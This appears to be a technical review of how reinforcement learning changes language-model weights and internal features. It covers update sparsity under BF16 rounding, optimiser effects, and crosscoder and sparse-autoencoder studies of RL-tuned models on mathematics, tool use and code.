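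They then tested whether training only the changed weights would give the same result. After a normal training run, they noted which weights had changed, went back to the starting model and repeated the training with all the other weights frozen. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. The partly frozen PRIME model scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. With PRIME, 90.5% of the final weights matched those of the fully trained model, and with DPO, 94.0% did.

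These matches are less impressive than they sound because the researchers froze exactly the weights that full training had left unchanged, so those weights matched automatically. If the full PRIME run left 77% of its weights unchanged, as in a released PRIME model, only about 59% of the unfrozen weights ended up with the same value in both runs. All the weights matched within a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but that is weak evidence unless many of them moved by more than 0.0001 during training. The test scores do show that the model could learn the task with the other weights frozen, although the researchers needed a complete training run to identify which weights to freeze.

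Separate runs also changed many of the same weights. When two runs, which appear to have used DPO, differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the shared weights made up 59% of those changed in one run and 33% of those changed in the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

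Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that RL concentrates its changes in a small subnetwork that is partly the same from run to run. Later work suggests that most of the "unchanged" weights do move during training, by amounts too small to show up in the saved checkpoint. If so, the small subnetwork is weaker evidence that RL adds few new concepts.

### How rounding hides small updates

The models in this comparison store each weight in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.05 lies between 1/32 (0.03125) and 1/16 (0.0625), where neighbouring values are 0.03125/128, or about 0.00024, apart. An update changes the stored value only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two neighbouring values, about 0.00012 away.

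A single step of RL is usually much smaller than that. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trace this to Adam, the standard optimiser, which changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is 0.001 at every step, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 0.001. If it is 10 at every step, both are 10. The weight moves by about $\eta$ either way. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.05 therefore needs roughly 120 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes.

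Whether those steps add up depends on how the trainer stores the weights. If it keeps only the BF16 values, rounding erases each small step and the weight never changes. The standard method is to keep a 32-bit master copy and round it to BF16 for each pass through the model. Near 0.05, 32-bit values are about 0.000000004 apart, so the master copy changes with every step, and the BF16 value changes once enough steps accumulate.

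Miahi and Belilovsky measured both gradients and weights while training five models with GRPO on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. The sizes of the weights explain most of this. At the learning rate they used, 0.000003, a typical step can change a weight's BF16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights were larger. (A larger weight can still change if earlier steps have already brought it close to a midpoint.)

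In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-bit and BF16 copies of the weights in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each update changed more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the BF16 weights. This held for several RL algorithms and for an agent. In one GRPO run, 2.4% of the weights changed in a 16-bit format with finer spacing than BF16, and 0.07% changed in an 8-bit format. How sparse the same training looks therefore depends on the format used to inspect the weights.

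These figures describe single updates, so they can't be compared directly with the 77% or 86% for whole training runs. The same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update that Hu and colleagues tracked, 72% to 77% of the changed weights had changed before. If each step instead changed a different 1% of the weights, all of them would have changed after 100 steps.

The most direct test is to train entirely in 32 bits, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did in *RL's Razor*. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, the sparsity then disappeared. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *The Path Not Taken* that the sparsity mostly vanished in that experiment and that the model did no better on its tasks. RL therefore seems to move almost every weight a little. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 72% of the weights in a PRIME run were never updated, but it is safer to conclude only that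 the stored values of those weights never changed.

### Models trained on code

The update sparsity of 77.0% is for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a released model whose training almost certainly included code. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses coding problems from the code part of the PRIME dataset, which contains about 25,000 problems from programming contests and similar sources. The 77.0% therefore probably reflects training on both mathematics and code. The experiment with frozen weights was a separate run on mathematics alone.

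Zhu and colleagues examined DeepCoder and Archer-Code, two models whose RL training used only code. Both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value stayed identical, bit for bit. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured some of the same checkpoints with the older tolerance of 0.00001.

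| Model | Data for RL | Unchanged, exact comparison | Unchanged within 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Code | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| Archer-Code-1.5B | Code | 52.5% | – |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Mathematics and code | 69.5% | – |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | Mathematics and probably code | 75.3% | 77.0% |

(For the Eurus model, the "exact" figure allows a difference of 0.00000001.)

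The exact comparison shows that RL changed more than half of DeepCoder's weights, too many to call a small subnetwork. The two code models changed slightly more than the mathematics model with the same starting point, but three models are too few to show that training on code caused the difference.

The gap between the two measurements of DeepCoder is harder to explain. A fixed tolerance hides some changes, but only to weights below about 0.002. Near 0.001, for example, BF16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In a Qwen model of the same size that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, only about 5% of the weights were below 0.0016. If DeepCoder is similar, the tolerance accounts for perhaps 6 of the 25 percentage points. The two groups may also have handled the files' number formats differently.

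For other models, update sparsity depends heavily on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues report an update sparsity of 80.8% for a Mistral model trained by RL on mathematics, but this falls to 52.5% with a tolerance of 0.00000001. Update sparsity figures are hard to interpret without the number format and the tolerance.

### Learning rate, data and training length

If rounding hides updates that are too small, a higher learning rate should reveal more of them. Zhu and colleagues tested this and found that most of the sparsity disappeared. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the share of nonzero updates also grows with the learning rate in BF16 training with DPO.

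SFT typically uses higher learning rates than RL, which complicates the comparison between them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that their GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so researchers can't simply raise the rate for RL to match. Some of the difference between 6–15% and 68.5–96% may come from the learning rate rather than from anything specific to learning from rewards.

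Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of RL updates mainly to the training data. Learning from text that a model already assigns high probability should require only small changes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, about as many as RL does, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model barely changed update sparsity, which went from 69.8% to 68.8%. These results are good evidence that the reward itself doesn't make updates sparse. But several of the comparisons used checkpoints that other groups had trained, so the learning rate and the length of training may have varied along with the data.

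Sparsity also tends to fall as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, through training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the RL method from which GRPO derives. The share of unchanged weights declined gradually, while accuracy went up and down. Zhu and colleagues' results are consistent with this trend. They examined two models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a broad mixture that included code, one of them for more than 3,000 steps. Training left only 38.4% and 36.3% of the weights unchanged.

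Update sparsity would decline like this if small movements accumulated until they crossed a rounding boundary. The decline may eventually stop, however. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, update sparsity levelled off at around 80%. Updates that push a weight back and forth can cancel out, and further changes to a weight that has already changed don't lower sparsity.

### Plain gradient descent

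*Do We Need Adam?* provides the clearest test on code. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on the same coding problems using two optimisers. One was AdamW, the usual version of Adam. The other was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply multiplies the gradient by the learning rate:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g$$

Training with AdamW changed about 136 million of the model's 1.7 billion weights, leaving 92.0% the same. Training with SGD changed only about 1 million, leaving 99.94% the same. Even so, the SGD model's average success rate on a single attempt was 8.7 percentage points higher across four coding benchmarks. With ten attempts at each problem, the advantage shrank to 1.6 points.

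SGD probably changes fewer weights than Adam because it doesn't rescale the gradients. Adam moves a weight with a small but consistent gradient almost as far as one with a large gradient. SGD moves the weight with the small gradient much less, so its BF16 value is less likely to change. SGD needed a much higher learning rate, but most weights still moved too little to change their BF16 values.

The effective rank of the updates also fell, from 88% of the maximum to 24%. The share of changed weights and the nearly full rank, which both seemed characteristic of RL, therefore depend heavily on the optimiser. If two researchers trained the same base model on the same code with different optimisers, their counts of changed weights could differ by a factor of more than 100 even though both models learned the task.

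This experiment doesn't rule out the subnetwork idea altogether. It shows that changing very few stored weights can be enough to learn to program better. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, went a step further and picked a useful set of weights before training began. For each weight $\theta_i$, they estimated the diagonal Fisher information,

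$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average is over the model's own answers. A large value means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on how likely those answers are. They prove that the expected gradient $g_i$ of an RL step satisfies

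$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(r - \bar{r})^2\right]}\; \sqrt{F_i}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\bar{r}$ is its average for the prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward and a pass rate of 25%, the first factor is 0.43, the same standard deviation as in the GRPO example with 16 programs. A weight with a small $F_i$ therefore has a small expected gradient, whatever the reward happens to measure.

In a mathematics run on a small Qwen model, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of those with the largest gradients. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest initial Fisher values, with the rest frozen, achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% achieved 99%. Training random sets of weights of the same size worked substantially less well.

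These results are compatible with dense gradients, because a gradient can be non-zero for almost every weight and still be large for only a few. A small set of weights may therefore be enough to learn a task, but ordinary training with Adam isn't restricted to that set, and Zhang and colleagues point out that other sets might work too.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues agree that the sparsity is partly an effect of rounding, but they argue that rounding reveals an underlying bias in where RL changes a model. Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates.

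The "KL anchor" limits the size of each step. Because RL trains on the model's own samples, one step should change its output probabilities only slightly. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence that a step can cause, then for small steps the change in the weights, $\Delta$, approximately satisfies

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum sensitivity of the outputs to changes in the directions of the update. Reducing $K$ to a quarter halves the largest possible step.

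"Model geometry" then determines where the step goes. A pretrained weight matrix amplifies its input most along a few principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL mostly avoids the weights that contribute most to these directions. To find these "principal weights", they rebuild each matrix from its strongest directions alone and select the largest entries. The last gate is BF16 precision, which hides the tiny updates in regions that RL only weakly changes.

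Reinforcement learning (RL) rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did, including in a pair of models with similar mathematics scores. The weights that RL visibly changed included fewer principal weights than expected by chance. Five RL runs from the same model, on different data, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated or rearranged the weights of some layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap with a normal run dropped to the chance level in those layers only.

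Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern. BF16 values are further apart for large weights, and principal weights tend to be large. If Adam moved all weights by the same amount, the stored updates would still appear to avoid principal weights, and different runs would still overlap because the same small weights would change most easily. Zhu and colleagues found that RL updates fall on small weights more often than chance. They also found that principal weights changed even less often once they excluded the small ones, but rounding predicts this too. The rotation experiment doesn't rule out rounding, because rotating a layer also changes which weights are small.

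They argue that precision alone can't explain the uneven changes because their training software keeps optimiser states and gradient sums in 32 bits. This does prevent small gradients from being lost before they reach the weights. However, the weights in the 32-bit copy could move fairly evenly and still appear to move unevenly after rounding. Settling the question would require comparing how far principal and non-principal weights of the same size move in that copy.

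Zhu and colleagues also tried freezing different groups of weights. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced a normal run, while training only the half with the highest principal scores did worst. The theory is therefore useful for choosing which weights to train. But BF16 would also be most likely to hide updates to the high-scoring weights, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The difference in rotation between RL and SFT is probably the best evidence for a real geometric difference, although a lower learning rate would also contribute to it.

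Even if RL favours certain locations, it doesn't necessarily make the same changes there each time. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of pairs of RL-tuned models with the same starting point and found them almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found. If one run changes two weights by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), the updates affect the same weights but are perpendicular. The starting model may therefore influence which weights visibly change without determining how they change.

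### From changed weights to latents

A crosscoder takes only activations as input, and changing a few weights can affect many of them. Suppose a matrix has 4,000 rows and columns, and training changes 10% of its weights, scattered evenly. Each output number is a sum of 4,000 terms, one per input, so about 400 terms in each sum have a changed weight. Even if only 0.06% of the weights changed, as in the SGD run on code, about 91% of the output numbers would still depend on at least one changed weight.

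The output shifts more when the effects of the weight changes add up than when they cancel. Suppose that every input is +1 or −1 and that each of the 400 changed weights moved by 0.00024, one BF16 step for a weight near 0.05. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, their effects mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about $\sqrt{400} \times 0.00024$, or 0.005. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output shifts by $400 \times 0.00024$, or about 0.1, which is 20 times as much with the same update sparsity. Training for a reward could favour changes whose effects add up on the kinds of programs where this helps.

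The number of changed weights also doesn't determine the number of new directions. An update can change all 16 million weights in the matrix and still shift every output along a single direction, if every column of the update is a multiple of the same vector. Such an update could appear as one new latent. An update that changes only the 4,000 weights on the diagonal leaves 99.975% of the matrix untouched, but it has full rank, so it can shift the output in 4,000 independent directions.

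Full rank in a weight update is an unreliable sign that training made many independent changes, partly because rounding can turn a single coordinated change into a full-rank one. For example, if training adds 0.0001 to all four weights of a two-by-two matrix, the update has rank 1. But if only the two weights on the diagonal cross a rounding boundary, the stored update has rank 2. High rank also doesn't indicate how large the change in each direction is, or whether any text the model reads would activate it.

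Activations can change substantially without producing a new latent. Small changes to the weights could strengthen an existing direction or make it active on half-written functions where it was previously inactive. Update sparsity doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and it is separate from how many tokens the two models predict differently. The sparsity of RL updates is therefore no reason to expect either few or many new latents.

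As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published both update sparsity and a comparison of latents for the same pair of models. It is therefore unclear whether sparse updates are connected to the small number of latents specific to RL-tuned models that crosscoder studies have found so far. Shi, Han and colleagues used crosscoders to compare tuned models with their base. Among studies of update sparsity, Wu and colleagues probably came closest. They also compared the activations of RL-tuned models on mathematics problems, but they reduced those activations to two dimensions, which captured about two-thirds of the variance, and did not break them down into latents.

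## What crosscoders have found in RL-trained models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a crosscoder comparison between a base model and a checkpoint trained only by code RL. The nearest result on code comes from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoder before RL, kept it fixed, and ran Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its RL-tuned version on identical solutions to coding and mathematics problems. After RL, 94.3% to 97.1% of the top 1,000 latents remained in the top 1,000.

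This is a weak test for new concepts because a latent could become four times as strong and stay on the list, and a dictionary trained before RL has no entry for a concept that appears only afterwards. The training was also unusual. SAEPO compares the latents on each token with those in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and gives more credit to tokens that resemble the correct ones, rather than giving every token the same credit. A dictionary therefore helped shape the training as well as measure its effects, and ordinary code RL might change the latents by a larger or smaller amount.

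The other evidence comes from mathematics and tool use.

### RL and SFT on the same problems

For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues trained an RL model and an SFT model from each of two starting models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For SFT, they trained the models to imitate complete solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those that reached the right answer. On the MATH500 benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.0%, its SFT version 68.4% and its RL version 77.0%.

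They then trained one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and RL models. In both, most latents had a normalised relative norm near 0.5, so they were about equally strong before and after training. After SFT, many latents scored above 0.8, meaning their tuned vector was more than four times as long as their base vector. Others scored close to 0, as if SFT had removed them. After RL, very few latents scored near 0 or 1. The researchers found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

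Two separate crosscoders can't show whether SFT and RL taught the model the same things, because each has its own dictionary. The researchers therefore also trained a crosscoder on all three models at once and gave each latent a Model Attribution Score. For the RL-tuned model, the score is

$$\text{MAS}_{RL} = \frac{\|d^{RL}\|_1}{\|d^{base}\|_1 + \|d^{SFT}\|_1 + \|d^{RL}\|_1}$$

The scores for the three models add up to 1, so a latent that is equally strong in all of them scores 1/3 for each. A latent with decoder norms of 0.2 in the base model, 1.0 in the SFT model and 0.8 in the RL model has scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. In this three-model comparison too, many latents had high SFT scores and far fewer had high RL scores.

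However, a latent scores close to 1 for RL only if it is absent from both the base model and the SFT model. In the example, RL made the latent four times as strong, but its RL score of 0.4 is only slightly above 1/3. A concept that the base model lacks and both tuned models learned equally well would score 0.5 for each. Two models trained on the same mathematics problems probably learned many of the same things, so the two-model crosscoders are better evidence of how much RL added.

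### Other reasons for the difference

The learning rate was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL. The settings suggest that RL made two updates for every one in SFT, but with Adam, SFT could still have moved each weight about 25 times as far. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the size of the updates. It would be interesting to see how many model-specific latents SFT produces at the lower rate.

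The crosscoders' training text may also have favoured SFT. Half of it was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and the rest was general text. The SFT model had learned to imitate long solutions by another reasoning model, so the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning probably resembled its training data. The RL-tuned model had learned from its own solutions, which were not in the crosscoders' training text.

The crosscoders also used only the middle layer, where RL may change little. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained sparse autoencoders at several layers of a small 28-layer Qwen model. After RL on mathematics, the largest change in any latent's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 at layer 27. If the models that Shi and colleagues trained changed in the same way, the crosscoders missed the layers where RL had the most effect.

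They also used the L1 penalty, and nearly all the tuned-only latents that Minder and colleagues found with it in an RL-tuned reasoning model were false. Because this error adds tuned-only latents, it can't explain why there were so few after RL. But it could have inflated the number after SFT, and most of the few latents that looked specific to RL may also be false. A crosscoder with limited capacity can also miss small differences, so the true number of new latents after RL could be lower or higher than the histograms suggest.

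Baek and Tegmark's study of distilled reasoning models covers only the SFT side of this comparison. They looked for latents linked to particular kinds of reasoning, partly by checking which were active on words such as "wait". Even in these models, strongly model-specific latents were rare compared with shared ones. The difference between SFT and RL is therefore one of degree, and we can't infer from a distilled model's reasoning latents whether RL alone would produce them.

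### Latents linked to gains on other tasks

RL on mathematics also improved some scores outside mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA. Shi and colleagues looked for latents that could explain these gains. For each of five multiple-choice tasks, they took the questions that only the RL-tuned model answered correctly and kept the latents whose average activation difference was more than 20% of the highest for that task. Fifty latents met this threshold on all five tasks for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B.

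The top latents for different tasks sometimes overlapped by more than 80%, which the researchers take as a sign that these latents are general-purpose. But the error that Yu and colleagues found in encoding each model separately could also make the same latents rank highest on every task. Multiple-choice prompts also tend to end with similar tokens, so some of these latents may only represent being about to choose an option.

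To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers set them to zero in the RL-tuned model and to a fixed value of 3.0 in the base model. They also did this on LogiQA and PIQA, two tasks they hadn't used to choose the latents. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Removed from RL model, Qwen3-4B | Removed from RL model, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified in base model, Qwen3-4B | Amplified in base model, Qwen2.5-7B |
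|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

These numbers are less impressive than they look because they come only from questions that the RL-tuned model got right and the base model got wrong. The RL-tuned model's accuracy could therefore only fall from 100%, and the base model's could only rise from 0%. If amplification only made the base model pick options at random, it would score about 25% on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50% on PIQA, which has two. The actual gains on both tasks were no better than that. Some results, such as those on SciQ, are clearly above 25%, so amplification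 may do more than randomize the answers. It is hard to say how much more without the same test on randomly chosen latents, which the researchers don't report.

Before RL, the model may also have been able to answer many of these questions some of the time. Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They sampled new answers from the pre-RL model without any intervention, and 23.5% were correct. The model solved every problem within 64 attempts.

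On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.6% before RL to 76.1% after it. The selected set still includes the questions that the model answered correctly only after RL, and the method treats them as examples of generalisation. Measuring the interventions on the full test set would show whether the latents improve overall accuracy.

Before RL, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give on a task with five options. A model of this size almost certainly has more relevant knowledge than that score reflects, and it probably had trouble expressing that knowledge as a choice of option. RL may have produced the large gain by fixing that problem, without improving the model's common sense. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model had the necessary knowledge and lacked only the signal to use it.

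### How much of the gain is formatting

Du and colleagues tried to separate improvements in reasoning from improvements in formatting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math with a reward that required the correct number inside an answer tag or box. Their strict score used the same rule, and their lenient score accepted the correct number in any format.

They also trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the model before RL and all the checkpoints from training. Each latent has the same direction throughout, so they could compare its activation before and after RL. Pooling also makes it possible for the dictionary to represent a concept that appears only after RL.

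The latents that RL strengthened most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of steps. Those it weakened were more often active on units, objects in the problem and connecting text. The researchers then added the strengthened latents' directions to the pre-RL model.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
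|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems. On that basis, RL raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 21 under strict scoring but only from 33 to 37 under lenient scoring, so most of the apparent improvement was in formatting. Steering reproduced this formatting improvement, but steering with random directions did not.

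This result is limited in two ways. The steering took place at layer 27, close to the output, where adding a direction can almost directly make a line break or an answer tag more likely. The autoencoder also left about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained, far more than the Gemma crosscoders did, so it could have missed changes in reasoning.

The researchers found a set of latents that seems to matter for arithmetic. Removing it from an RL-tuned model reduced lenient accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one point. But activating the arithmetic latents in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had gained. The model seems to need these latents at the right moments during a calculation, and constant activation can't provide that timing. Formatting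 is easier to reproduce because the same constant activation can help at many points in an answer.

When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting. Researchers who study only a short run could therefore easily underestimate what RL adds later.

### One latent for tool calls

Shportko and colleagues studied tool use, which is closer to what a coding agent does. They compared a model tuned for tool use with the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B, using 36 crosscoders with dedicated partitions and 12 ordinary ones. The tuned model came from *ToolRL* by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), who trained models with GRPO to choose tools and fill in their parameters.

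*ToolRL* rewards a model for how closely its tool call matches an annotated one, regardless of whether the call works. The model gets partial credit for the tool's name, the parameter names and their values. Suppose the correct call splits a list into chunks of 2, and the model chooses the right tool and parameter names but sets the chunk size to 3. The call gets 3 of 4 matching points, which the formula converts to 1.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. Correct formatting adds 1, for a total of 2.5 out of 4. In code RL, a program with the wrong chunk size would probably fail its tests and get no reward.

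The choice of base model creates a bigger problem. Qian and colleagues say they started from the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which were already instruction-tuned. If the released model came from those runs, comparing it with the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B reflects both instruction tuning and RL. The instruct model could already use tools to some extent before RL, when it scored 51.6% on the tool-use benchmark API-Bank, compared with 67.0% afterward. A tool-call latent missing from the pretrained model could therefore easily have appeared during instruction tuning.

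Shportko and colleagues ranked latents by how clearly they separated tool-use text from general text. In one crosscoder with dedicated partitions, they added 31 times the normal contribution of the top latent in the RL model's partition to that model's activations. This raised "tool correctness" by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 to 82. These were the best settings they tried, and they didn't repeat the test on new prompts. In an ordinary crosscoder, one latent raised tool correctness by 47.5 points and 33 latents raised it by 70.

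The baseline for the 65-point gain is unclear. In a separate test on 100 prompts, reconstructing the RL model's activations with the same crosscoder, without steering, gave 57% correctness. Adding 65 points to that would exceed 100%, so the baseline must have been 35% or lower. If it was the original model's score on the 100 prompts, 19%, the steered model would have reached about 84%. Steering would then have beaten reconstruction alone by about 27 points, which is still a large effect but much smaller than 65 points.

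The name "tool correctness" also overstates what is measured. A call counts as correct if its name roughly matches any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not the user needs that tool. In the paper's example, the prompt lists seven tools for lists and strings, apparently without a request from the user. Without steering, the model responds with a question about what the user wants, which counts as a failure. With steering, it generates a made-up user request to split a list and calls the matching tool, which counts as a success. Steering clearly makes the model more likely to call a tool, but it may not make the model better at deciding when to call one.

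The latent was active on the structure of a dialogue with a tool call followed by a response. The researchers describe the top latents in this partition as detectors of formatting templates, which fits with the formatting latents in mathematics. The mask sets the base decoder vector to zero in advance, so the latent's place in the RL partition doesn't show that the base model lacks the concept. Shared latents also worked well for steering, with 38 of them raising correctness by 62.5 points. The title, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, is stronger than the evidence, because one latent was enough to trigger tool calls but many others could trigger them too.

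The paper also maps decoder directions, and the RL model's dedicated latents form their own cluster on this map, while similar latents in an ordinary crosscoder don't. If the researchers concatenated each latent's two decoder vectors to make the map, the zeros imposed by the mask could alone produce much of this separation.

### When reconstruction changes behaviour

Replacing a model's activations with a good crosscoder's reconstruction should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. In this study, reconstruction raised the RL-tuned model's tool correctness from 19% to an average of 50.1%. All 48 crosscoders increased it, to between 26% and 83%.

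Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest latents removes noise and preserves what matters for tool use. This is possible, but an increase from 19% to 50% is as much a failure to reproduce the original model's behavior as an equal decrease would be. The crosscoder changed that behavior, so its latents may describe the altered model better than the original.

I think the crosscoders' training data is a more likely explanation. Half of the samples came from *ToolRL*, so tool calls were very common in the dictionary's training text. When the dictionary can't represent an activation exactly, it may replace it with something closer to a typical tool-use activation. The model would then call tools more often, including when it should have asked a question or answered directly, and the scoring couldn't distinguish this from a real improvement.

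The low starting score is also suspicious, because *ToolRL* trained the model on this kind of prompt. Shportko and colleagues limited each answer to 200 tokens, and the model has to write out its reasoning before it calls a tool, so some answers may have reached the limit before the tool call was complete. If reconstruction shortened the reasoning, that alone could have raised the score.

Lower reconstruction error didn't predict a larger gain, with a correlation of only 0.08 across the 48 crosscoders. Average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a crosscoder preserves the behaviour of interest. All 48 crosscoders used the same two models and the same 100 prompts, so the result is consistent across dictionary settings but could differ for other models or prompts.

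Reconstruction also raised the pretrained model's tool correctness from 0% to 6.8%. The model sometimes named a suitable tool in its text but never produced a call in the required format. The researchers call this increase "capability spillover" and attribute it to the shared latents. If the encoder received both models' activations, as in normal crosscoder training, information from the RL-tuned model could also have passed directly into the pretrained model's reconstruction.

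### What may be different for code

The studies broadly agree that RL leaves most latents in place. Even in the small mathematics model that Du and colleagues examined, 71.6% of the latents active before or after RL were active both before and after. If the same number were active each time, about 83% of the original latents remained. A short run of code RL is therefore unlikely to replace the base model's concepts wholesale, though it could add a small number of important new ones.

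Code RL will probably strengthen formatting latents too, because a correct program still fails if the grader can't find it in the answer or if the function has the wrong name. The effect should be largest when training starts from a pretrained model, and smaller when earlier SFT has already taught the expected format. Either way, someone who looks only at the latents that changed most could find latents for code-block markers and function headers but miss a weaker one that detects faulty loop bounds.

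The finding that RL adds few new latents may not carry over to code. In the mathematics experiments, the reward depended on the final answer and sometimes its format, so the model could make a mistake along the way and still get full credit. In a program, one wrong condition in the middle can make the whole program fail. Code RL could therefore be more likely to change what the model represents while it is writing. The mathematics training runs were also fairly short. Shi and colleagues went through their problems once, in about 370 batches, whereas some of the RL-tuned models in the weight studies trained for thousands of steps.

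The evidence that RL mainly brings out existing abilities is also stronger for easy problems. A base model that solves a school mathematics problem in one of four attempts already has most of what it needs, but this argument is much less convincing for a repository bug that the base model never fixes in hundreds of attempts.

I would be especially cautious about the general-purpose latents that Shi and colleagues identified. The latents were tested on multiple-choice questions, where a small intervention can change the chosen option, but not on any coding task. Writing a program takes hundreds of tokens, and the model needs different information at each one. Adding arithmetic latents to a base model had little success, and programming would probably be harder.

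## Following latents across training checkpoints

Comparing a model before and after RL shows what changed, but not when. A latent that is four times as strong at the end of training may have grown steadily or only in the last tenth of the run. The timing can help explain the change. If a latent for function headers strengthens just as the model starts giving its functions the right names, the change probably has more to do with formatting than with better algorithms. Studying the timing requires several checkpoints from the same run and a way to recognise the same latent in each.

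### Why an index doesn't identify a latent

A latent's index means nothing outside its own dictionary. Swapping latents 500 and 2,026, along with their encoder and decoder vectors, would leave every reconstruction and the loss unchanged. Latent 2,026, which Shi and colleagues use as an example, need not represent the same thing in their crosscoder for the base and SFT models as in their crosscoder for the base and RL models.

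Renumbering doesn't always solve this, because two dictionaries often contain different latents rather than the same ones in a different order. One training run might produce a single latent for faulty loop bounds, while another might produce separate latents for `for` loops and `while` loops. Some of the narrower latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found didn't appear in every run.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with three random seeds, and the reconstructions were consistently good. This is reassuring about the training procedure, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries agree, because different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

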